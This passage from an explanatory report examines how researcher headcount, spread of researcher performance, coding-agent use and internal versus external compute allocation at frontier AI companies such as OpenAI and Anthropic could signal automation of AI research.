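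Slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research even after AI can do every research task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do without people at the same cost and research that it actually does without them.

Headcount, compute allocation and capital share all give delayed warning because they record decisions that a company has already made. Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging for this reason, and warn that by the time the numbers look worrying there may be much less time to act. The last bottleneck they describe makes the delay worse. In the ten-task project, research still depends on people when automation reaches 90%, and that dependence ends only with the final ten percentage points. An outsider who sees that AI does nine of the tasks can't tell from payrolls or computing bills whether the tenth will take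 another month or another decade. Testing AI on the remaining tasks could give earlier warning, but those tasks tend to involve strategy and leadership, where benchmarks are scarcest.

### The numbers so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly, though most public headcounts cover all employees, not only researchers. Ho and Whitfill use a growth rate for OpenAI's staff of about 2.3 times a year after November 2022. Research seems to have been a shrinking share of that growth. 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, puts research roles at 23% of OpenAI's hiring in 2021 and 4.4% in 2024. It attributes these figures only to public industry data, so they are best treated as rough.

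OpenAI may well have hired as many researchers in 2024 as in 2021, even though they made up a smaller share of new hires. That would require total hiring to have grown 5.2-fold. If hiring grew in step with staff, by a factor of 2.3 a year, it would have grown 5.3-fold in just two years.

TrueUp puts Anthropic at 4,000 employees in the second half of 2026, up 171% in twelve months. That implies about 1,500 a year earlier, and presumably fewer in 2022 to 2024. Figures from the company's IPO prospectus allow a rough check. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, based on the previous twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, which makes $28.4 billion for the two quarters together. Dividing by $6.6 million gives about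 4,300 employees. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out half a year of revenue, but it is in the same range as TrueUp's count.

OpenAI was still recruiting heavily in 2026. FirstIn counted 749 open jobs in 33 of its teams on 21 August. At about the same time, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's "median researcher" was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. A company can evidently use agents heavily while still recruiting heavily, though many of the openings were surely outside research.

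Job advertisements are also an unreliable measure of hiring. OpenAI had advertised for a "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training" for 3.2 years. FirstIn interprets jobs that stay open for a long time as a sign that the standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts the offer. But a company might also hire many people through one advertisement that it leaves up, in which case the oldest advertisements would account for the most hires.

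More precise counts exist for parts of companies. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from company accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025. But a subsidiary's headcount falls if the company moves a team from London to San Francisco, and the figure of 110 doesn't separate researchers from salespeople.

The mix of junior and senior hiring is the hardest part to see from outside. FirstIn lists the ten OpenAI jobs that have been open the longest, and none has a level in its title. "Member of Technical Staff" could describe a new graduate or a professor. News coverage makes hiring look more senior than it is, because journalists write about famous recruits and seldom about graduates.

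### Other reasons for headcount to change

Funding is the most obvious confounder. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company with that much money can hire more researchers even if each project needs far fewer of them, as the thirty-researcher company did when its budget tripled. Anthropic's 171% growth in staff is therefore weak evidence against automation.

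Tight budgets can also slow hiring. In March 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft had told managers in its Azure cloud and North American sales groups to suspend hiring, and that the company often slows recruitment towards the end of its financial year. Chan and colleagues' definition would exclude the sales staff, but someone tracking Microsoft's total headcount could easily mistake the freeze for a response to AI.

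*Competition for talent* moves researchers between companies without changing how many the industry needs. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, returned in 2024 and moved to OpenAI in 2026, as 钛媒体 reports. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs among OpenAI's recruits. Each move lowers one company's count and raises another's, so counting researchers across the whole industry removes most of the distortion, but it also prevents comparison between a company that has automated a lot and one that hasn't. The list also includes ServiceNow's head of marketing, who would raise OpenAI's total headcount without adding a researcher.

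A shortage of candidates doesn't cancel out across companies in this way. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Carnegie suggests that this was due to more jobs in China and tighter American visa rules. An American company that can't fill its research posts will have the same flat headcount as one that no longer needs to fill them.

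*Mergers and changes of strategy* can outweigh every other influence on headcount. Research's share of OpenAI's hiring fell from 23% to 4.4% by 2024, before agents did much research. 钛媒体 attributes the drop to a shift from exploratory research to product development, which fits the timing much better than automation does. The same drop in 2026 would look like striking evidence of automation. Deals between companies can also add researchers outside normal hiring. Google brought Shazeer back through a $2.7 billion agreement to license Character.AI's technology, so a tracker of job advertisements would have missed him.

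*Contractors* can make employee headcount overstate or understate automation. If the team that filters training data pays an outside firm to write and check examples, it may need fewer employees, even though people still do all the work. If agents later replace the outside firm, automation rises but headcount doesn't change, because the contractors were never counted. This second error may matter more, because companies tend to contract out routine work with clear instructions, which is also the easiest work to hand to an agent. Employee headcount could therefore miss some of the earliest automation.

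### Better signals than the raw count

Output per researcher avoids the main weakness of headcount. In the ten-task project, human work per project falls from ten person-weeks to one whether compute is plentiful or scarce. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automating governance reviews, measures automation similarly. It works out how much labour a comparable workload needs before considering employment, because an organisation can use the hours it saves to take on more projects. It also cautions that a high success rate on routine cases may save less labour than it seems to, since the exceptions people still handle could take far more work than average.

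Only the company could measure this well, and it would need projects that stay comparable while research changes quickly. Outsiders can get only much poorer figures. Revenue per employee is the easiest to find, but it rises whenever customers buy more, even if researchers work exactly as before. The ranking that Fried reproduces puts Anthropic between the chip designer Nvidia, at $7.2 million, and the server maker Supermicro, at $5.6 million. All three sell into the AI boom, which explains their high revenue per employee more simply than any similarity in how they do research.

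OpenAI provides more direct evidence, finding that researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. But a larger computing budget also lets each researcher run more experiments, and OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these figures. Hours of human work per finished project would be more informative than either, if someone records them. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that jobs with the same payroll and the same AI can differ in hours worked and in the mix of tasks. This result concerns people on hourly contracts and may not apply to AI researchers, since flexible salaries can remove the distortion behind it. Still, a payroll total can't show whether a researcher spent the week writing code or checking code written by an agent.

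Hiring by seniority is a more promising measure for outsiders. Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that automation can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In the data-filter team, the company would keep the senior researcher who chooses the experiment but not the junior engineer who writes the filter. OpenAI called its first milestone an automated "research intern", and Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on whether a model could completely automate a junior researcher. A company can also stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, so junior hiring could fall well before total headcount does.

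Economists disagree about whether juniors will lose out. aleximas argues that when AI takes over routine analysis, professors and their research assistants can spend more time on ideas and judgement, which could increase demand for assistants. A company short of time may prefer experienced recruits for reasons unrelated to AI, especially if it can afford to hire them from competitors.

Comparing teams within one company would help separate these causes, and Chan and colleagues' definition already includes the necessary breakdown. If junior hiring fell only in the teams that rely most on agents, a shortage of money would be an unlikely cause, because it would normally affect other teams too. A change of strategy could affect a single team, but a company that winds down a project usually stops hiring senior people for it as well.

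## The spread of performance among researchers

A headcount treats researchers as interchangeable, but AI may help some of them much more than others. Chan and colleagues therefore include the distribution of performance in the same metric. They reason that a widening gap could mean AI tools have become powerful enough that researchers who use them well outperform those who don't, and that the gap could compound as the tools improve. This is plausible because agents still need steering, and a researcher who knows when to step in will get more out of the same agent. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

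A simple measure of spread is the output of the researcher at the 90th percentile divided by the output of the median researcher. If the median researcher finishes four experiments a month and the one at the 90th percentile finishes ten, the ratio is 2.5. The ratio doesn't change if everyone's output grows by the same factor. Its main weakness is that it ignores how far ahead the very best people are, which may matter a lot in research.

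### Two researchers with the same tool

Suppose one researcher produces 1 unit of research a month and a stronger colleague produces 2. With only two people, the ratio of the stronger researcher's output to the weaker one's can measure the spread, and it starts at 2. If AI multiplies output more for stronger researchers, doubling the weaker one's and quadrupling the stronger one's, they produce 2 and 8 units and the ratio rises to 4. If AI instead adds 10 units to each, because agents do whole projects equally well no matter who launches them, they produce 11 and 12 units and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

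The multiplying tool augments researchers, since its value depends on who uses it. The added units are closer to full automation. The gap between researchers therefore widens in the company that has automated less and nearly closes in the one that has automated more.

A company could also move from one state to the other. If agents add 4 units to each researcher's output after the tool has multiplied it, the two researchers produce 6 and 12 units. The ratio is back to its pre-AI value of 2, although both researchers now produce six times as much.

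| | Weaker researcher | Stronger researcher | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| AI multiplies output by skill | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 10 |
| AI multiplies, then adds 4 units each | 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 18 |
| AI only adds 10 units each | 11 | 12 | 1.1 | 23 |

Full automation narrows the gap between researchers only if everyone gets the same number of agents. If a researcher who produces 2 units alone gets enough agents to add 40, and one who produces 1 unit alone gets enough to add 10, their totals are 42 and 11, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3.8. The spread would then mostly reflect how managers allocate compute.

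### Who gains more

Early studies mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The number of problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Noy and Zhang (2023) set writing tasks for 453 professionals and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. It cut the time they took by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, using it raised the scores of below-average consultants by 43% and those of above-average consultants by 17%.

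Programmers fit the same pattern at first. Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. The assistant suggested the next lines of code, and the developer did everything else.

These results may be a poor guide to research with agents. The tasks were short, and a weaker worker could often recognise a good answer and use it. Researchers using agents have to decide what the agents should work on and notice when their results are wrong, which takes judgement that weaker researchers lack. *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this. It looked for AI-written code in more than 30 million GitHub contributions by about 160,000 developers. AI raised output by an estimated 3.6%, and although less experienced programmers used it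 more, only experienced ones became more productive. The study didn't assign AI at random, so experienced programmers may have differed in other ways, such as working on projects where AI was more useful.

*Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to this literature, says the real disagreement is about who gains from AI, since the average effect hides large differences between people. One study it covers is Anthropic's *Agentic Coding and Persistent Returns to Expertise* (June 2026), whose title suggests that experts keep their advantage when agents write the code.

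AI seems to have helped scientists who found writing in English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers posted considerably more papers to three preprint servers after they apparently began using language models. The increase was especially large among researchers in Asia. This narrows the gap in the number of papers, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

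The best-known evidence for a widening performance gap among scientists is unreliable. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best researchers at a materials laboratory but barely helped the weakest third. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

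None of the remaining studies measured researchers at a frontier AI company. The nearest thing to evidence from inside one is an anecdote from OpenAI, whose staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at the help sessions several teams ran for researchers, and one team has stopped holding them. If newcomers needed those sessions most, agents have probably helped them catch up with colleagues who already knew the systems.

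### Completed goals, compute budgets and pay

Testing the claim inside a company requires a measure of each researcher's performance, and Chan and colleagues suggest four: completed goals, code commits, salaries and compute budgets. They warn that individual contributions to joint work are hard to separate, and that a breakthrough can follow a long unproductive period. A researcher could therefore rank near the bottom on a quarterly measure just before their most important discovery.

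Companies already record *completed goals*, and Chan and colleagues would adjust them for difficulty. But managers tend to set harder goals once AI makes the old ones easy, which hides the improvement. Completion rates also have a ceiling. If the median researcher meets 80% of their goals, a researcher who meets every goal scores only 1.25 times the median. Someone who used agents to do five times the planned work would get the same score as someone who did only the planned work.

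*Compute budgets* show how much a company trusts a researcher with its scarcest resource, but they also depend on the subject. Someone who works on pre-training needs far more chips than someone who tests small models, regardless of who is the better researcher. Budgets also affect the performance they are supposed to measure. A researcher with more chips can run more experiments and is more likely to find something, and so may get a larger budget the next year. This would widen the spread even if nobody used AI tools.

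*Pay* is appealing as evidence because companies back it with their own money, and pay at the top of the market has risen sharply. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Later that summer The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Larger computing budgets are a simpler explanation for these offers than AI having made the best researchers much more productive than the rest. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, a researcher whose judgement makes that spending 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. Ten years earlier, a researcher with the same advantage over colleagues might have improved the use of $10 million of compute, and been worth $100,000. The timing also doesn't fit the AI explanation well. According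 to OpenAI, its median researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, after the bidding had begun.

Pay also depends on rival offers and on when someone received their shares. Two equally good researchers can end up with very different pay because one joined before the company's value rose.

Outsiders can rarely see how a company's staff costs are distributed. Staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost an average of £2.3 million each, but the average would be the same whether all 110 cost that much or ten cost £20 million each and the other hundred about £530,000 each. Companies have little incentive to publish more detail. Chan and colleagues expect that sharing salaries could attract public criticism and cause friction between employees.

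### Eight times as much code

Code is easier to count. *Commits*, the batches of changes that programmers save to a shared project, vary in size because some people save every small correction and others save a week's work at once. Measuring the amount of code that a company merges into its projects avoids this problem. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

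Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this means for research in METR's July note, which presents the conclusions as Kwa's own and says that others at METR disagree. Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = C^α × N^(1−α)

C is the amount of code a researcher writes, N is everything else they do, and α is the share of their time that they spent coding before AI. Kwa sets α at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked, and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, which is the researcher uplift.

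The result hardly changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. (This elasticity concerns tasks within a researcher's job, whereas the earlier one concerned labour and compute.) Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, so the eightfold increase reflects both how much faster they code and how much of their time they choose to spend on it. Solving Kwa's equations for three elasticities gives the following:

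| Elasticity between coding and other work | Increase in code per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

When the two are complements, researchers code much faster but spend less time on it. When they are substitutes, researchers code most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel out. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

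AI progress also depends on compute, so it didn't necessarily double in speed. Using a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.77 if compute stayed the same. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was well short of a doubling.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI often takes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use it. Kwa's central estimate from these data is 1.83, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when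 AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Later models don't seem to have become wordier fast enough to account for that rise.

Some of the new code may also have little value. People at METR use agents to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's model partly accounts for this, since each extra line adds less value than the one before. But it still assumes that researchers stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and they may not if they enjoy working with agents or if managers admire large code counts. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that if AI is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The uplift would then be about 1.6. In Kwa's basic model, the uplift falls below 2 if verbosity and low-value code together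 account for more than half of the volume, which seems plausible.

The group of contributors may have changed as well. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If sales staff start writing small tools with AI, they probably lower the average, and if occasional contributors stop, the average rises without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large.

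The eightfold figure is an average, which is a more serious problem for measuring spread. Suppose ten contributors used to write equal amounts of code. If each now writes eight times as much, the spread hasn't changed. If nine write twice as much and the tenth writes 62 times as much, the average increase is still eightfold, but the top contributor now writes 31 times as much as each of the others. Concentration also weakens Kwa's inference. In the second case, taking the square root for each person gives an uplift of 1.4 for nine of them and 7.9 for the tenth, or about 2.1 on average, compared with 2.8 if all ten had improved equally. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the median alongside the average.

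Epoch AI's study of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives limited evidence about the top of the distribution at OpenAI. Epoch had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each contribution without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of contributors' days included work estimated at more than 24 hours, and a year later 8% did. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The rise also doesn't necessarily mean a wider spread. If everyone's output had doubled, more days would have passed the 24-hour mark while the ratio of the best to the median stayed the same.

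### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI has published a distribution across its researchers, though it measures their use of agents, not their performance. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI updated the figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the October median was $2,400, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105%.

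| 2026 | Median per day | 90th percentile per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | about 12 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 | about 7.6 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | about 9.6 |

The ratio fell by a third within weeks and then rose by a quarter, while use grew rapidly throughout. If the ratio measured how strongly AI rewards skill, that reward would have changed by the same amounts.

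Even the dollar amounts are easy to misread. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers use more than $23,000 a day, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day". The figure values their use at list prices, which may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI. A researcher can also move up the distribution without doing anything differently. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's explanation that use can rise because people are more active, because they switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them behave differently.

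Part of the gap may also reflect differences between jobs, such as project management and programming, because OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher includes project managers. Some kinds of work also suit agents better. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Two equally skilled people with those two jobs would get very different amounts of useful work from an agent. OpenAI also reported that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. This is not good evidence that researchers' performance improved twice as much as engineers'.

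More use doesn't reliably produce more research either. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* puts the average researcher's use in July at $162 a day. If that figure is a median, as the matching August figure is, use rose about fifteenfold by October. Yet *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment on OpenAI's November charts, points out that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Either a shortage of compute for experiments or agents doing work that doesn't lead to experiments could explain this. In both cases, the heaviest users may be achieving much less than their use suggests.

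Much of the gap could come from some people adopting agents earlier. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds that the value of agent use by the company's researchers is growing very fast. If each person's use doubles monthly, someone who started a month earlier uses twice as much, and a ratio of 9.6 corresponds to a head start of a little over three months. Unlike a gap based on skill, this one would close once the early adopters' use levelled off.

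OpenAI could test this by following the same researchers for a year and comparing their use of agents with the work they finish. It would also need to know how productive they were before they had agents, because the heaviest users may already have been its best researchers.

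## How compute is divided between research activities

When researchers hand work to agents, the computing those agents use counts as internal inference. Chan and colleagues list internal inference as one of seven categories in a separate indicator, the distribution of compute. Three others are stages of training: *pre-training* on a vast amount of data, *mid-training* on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection, and *post-training*, which turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning. The remaining three are evaluation, experiments and external deployment (also called external inference).

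A shift towards internal inference suggests automation because agents, unlike people, run on chips. When an agent takes over writing a training-data filter from an engineer, work that appeared only on the payroll starts to appear in the computing records. These records also change sooner than headcount, since a company may need a year to change its hiring, while a researcher can start ten agents in an afternoon.

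Internal inference also grows when a company gets bigger, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with external inference. If a company doubles in size and both double, the ratio of internal to external inference stays the same. A rising ratio would mean that the company's own use of AI was growing faster than its business.

### Customers as a yardstick

Comparing internal with external inference works only if customer demand grows for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company uses 5 units of compute for internal inference and 50 for external, a ratio of 10%. A year later it has the same researchers, but their agents do three times as much of the work and so use 15 units. Customers now use 150 units, so the ratio is still 10%, and an outsider would see a growing business and no automation.

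Something like this is likely, because a better coding agent attracts both researchers and customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that demand for frontier models grew very quickly that year, particularly for coding and agents. If Anthropic's external inference grew in line with its revenue, its internal inference would have had to more than triple in three months to keep the ratio between the two steady.

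The ratio can also rise without any automation. A company might withdraw a popular model from sale, perhaps over safety concerns, but keep using it internally. If external inference falls from 50 units to 25, the researchers' 5 units make a ratio of 20%, twice the earlier figure, although nobody at the company works differently. Withholding a new model also raises the ratio, but more slowly, if customers move to a competitor. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the split between internal and external inference could depend heavily on market conditions and what investors want. A company that needs revenue may limit its own researchers' computing to serve customers, while one that has just raised money can put its researchers first.

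The share of research compute used for internal inference excludes customer use, but it has a similar problem because automation also gives a company a reason to expand the rest of its research computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to scale up research compute in proportion, since untested ideas are worth little. The paper uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone would speed up progress by 46%, while doubling compute as well would double it. If a company increased both, its agents' share of research compute could stay flat while the agents did far more work.

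Internal inference per researcher avoids both problems. In the first example it triples, regardless of what customers do or how many experiments the company runs. The measure still depends on how much computing an agent needs for a given amount of work and on what the company counts as internal inference.

### What counts as internal inference

The same month of compute use can be reported as very different figures. For example, a company might use 50 units of compute to serve customers and 150 for research. The research compute consists of 30 units for pre-training and mid-training, 40 for post-training, 10 for evaluation, 60 for experiments and 10 for the agents' inference.

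Reinforcement learning is the first difficulty, because it consists largely of inference. Perhaps 30 of the 40 post-training units are spent on the model attempting tasks, and 10 on adjusting the model afterwards. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts these attempts as internal inference, together with evaluations and coding agents. Chan and colleagues list evaluation separately and give only coding and research agents as examples of internal inference. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a company that doubled its reinforcement learning would add 30 units to internal inference without handing any more research to AI.

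Compute spent writing training data is harder to classify. If the agents use 4 of their 10 units to write examples for the next model, the company could reasonably count those units as training. But people used to write such examples, so leaving the units out of the agents' total would miss some real automation. Including them would overstate it, because much of this data, like the thousand environments that one company employee generated, would never have existed if people had had to write it. Even external inference can contribute to research, since companies may train on their customers' conversations.

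Experiments that agents launch cause the largest discrepancy. An agent might use one unit of compute to plan a test and read the results, and fifty to train the models in between. A company that classifies compute by type would record one unit of internal inference, while a company that classifies it by who started the work would record 51 units of AI-driven research. If agents launched 45 of the 60 units of experiments in the example, the choice between these two methods matters more than all the other choices.

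| What the company counts | Units | Share of research compute | Ratio to external inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' inference, except for writing training data | 6 | 4% | 12% |
| All of the agents' inference | 10 | 7% | 20% |
| The same, plus evaluations and reinforcement-learning attempts | 50 | 33% | 100% |
| Agents' inference plus the experiments they launched | 55 | 37% | 110% |

The measure in the second row, probably the most natural definition, could even fall as automation advances. Agents that mostly write code use a lot of inference and launch few large jobs. If the company later trusts them to run big experiments on their own, most of the added compute is counted as experiments, and the share for internal inference shrinks.

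More efficient inference has a similar effect. If engineers cut the agents' compute per task to a fifth, and researchers then give them four times as much work, the agents' compute falls from 10 units to 8. Chan and colleagues list such efficiency gains among the indicator's limitations. Compute use can also rise when researchers switch to a larger model that generates longer reasoning for the same tasks.

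The measured split between activities also depends on the unit. Chan and colleagues would count FLOP, or arithmetic operations, while Dean and Larsen would count hours of chip time, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is in dollars. Internal inference tends to look smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours or dollars, because a chip generating text often waits for data from its memory and leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

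Splitting internal inference by the kind of work is more informative. OpenAI sorted the tokens (word fragments that models read and write) produced by its coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. The growth across categories is good evidence that agents took on a wider range of work. The small fraction for planning is weaker evidence that they had little influence on decisions, because choosing an experiment may take a paragraph while the code to run it may take thousands of lines.

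### Estimates from outside

Many frontier companies stopped publishing even their pre-training compute in 2024, as Chan and colleagues note, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. The best public breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is still Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, with about $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Based on Denain and Wu's figure for final training runs, roughly $0.5 billion of the research spending went to those runs and $4.5 billion, about two thirds of the company's compute spending, went to all other research.

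Coding agents were probably a tiny part of this. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference later grew a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it was no higher in 2024, coding agents used at most $50 million of OpenAI's research compute that year, less than 3% of what the company spent on inference. The 2024 figures therefore show how a company used its compute before agents did much of its research.

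Epoch AI has since estimated how much computing power each leading developer had at the end of 2025. It gives the totals in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | The company's own figure for its electrical capacity |
| Anthropic | more than 1 million | A leaked OpenAI memo and the size of an Amazon campus built for Anthropic |
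| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google's split between its cloud business and other uses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

The last two rows are little more than informed guesses, since both laboratories share chips with a parent company that also uses them for other work, such as choosing advertisements. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's stated capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, assumes that the company's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and calculates how many that much power could run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate of 1.74 million.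 The figure for Anthropic depends partly on what a competitor told its investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which covers research, training and inference together and doesn't divide the total between them. An outsider couldn't find internal inference by subtracting everything else either, because the total is too uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. If agents for its own staff took up 5% of the central estimate, they would use 87,000 H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of the width of the interval.

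Even the measured amount of external inference depends on accounting. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic pays for this computing and records all of the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, didn't pay for it and recorded only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its total for Anthropic includes this computing, but its total for OpenAI probably doesn't. The computing Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own computing.

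That is enough to distort a comparison between the two companies. If a company has 100 units of compute, with 30 serving customers and 5 running its own agents, its ratio of internal to external inference is 17%. Adding 25 units that a cloud partner runs for customers lowers the ratio to 9%. In May 2026, Epoch AI described partner-run inference as an addition of roughly 25% to Anthropic's total, but by September it treated this inference as about 10% of a total that already included it.

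### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures on its compute allocation that outsiders can't estimate. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took up about 12% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July, and safety work about 6%. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company based the figures on a tally of its compute use over that period.

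How much automation 12% represents depends on what "AI-driven" covers. If it covers only the agents' own inference, the agents may also have launched experiments that used much more compute. If it includes those experiments, the agents' own inference used less than 12%. The example company's share ranged from 4% to 37% depending on this kind of choice. The 12% figure needn't match Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of research work in August, because that index measures work, not compute.

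On either reading, the sum is large. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went to research, 12% of the research half would be about $600 million a quarter.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautioned against treating safety research's share of compute as a measure of the company's total effort on safety, because this research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. For example, a team that studies how a finished model behaves may employ many people and use few chips. The two percentages may also overlap, since an agent can do safety research.

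Data from a single week gives a rough level for AI-driven research but can't show a trend, which is what this indicator is meant to detect. OpenAI, by contrast, has published how fast its internal coding inference grew but not how large it became. Combining the two would require assuming that the companies are alike and count the same things.

The share may also go out of date quickly. The value of agent use at OpenAI doubled roughly every month in 2026. If Anthropic's AI-driven research had grown that fast while its other research computing stayed the same, the 12% share in mid-July would have reached 35% by the time Anthropic published the figure in mid-September. Nothing in particular suggests that this happened, but an outsider couldn't have ruled it out from the July figure.

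Anthropic also argues that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor such measurements. They could fairly easily check how many chips ran and for how long. Checking that 12% of the work was AI-driven is harder, because someone has to decide what each job was for and who was really directing it.

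### OpenAI's restrictions in August

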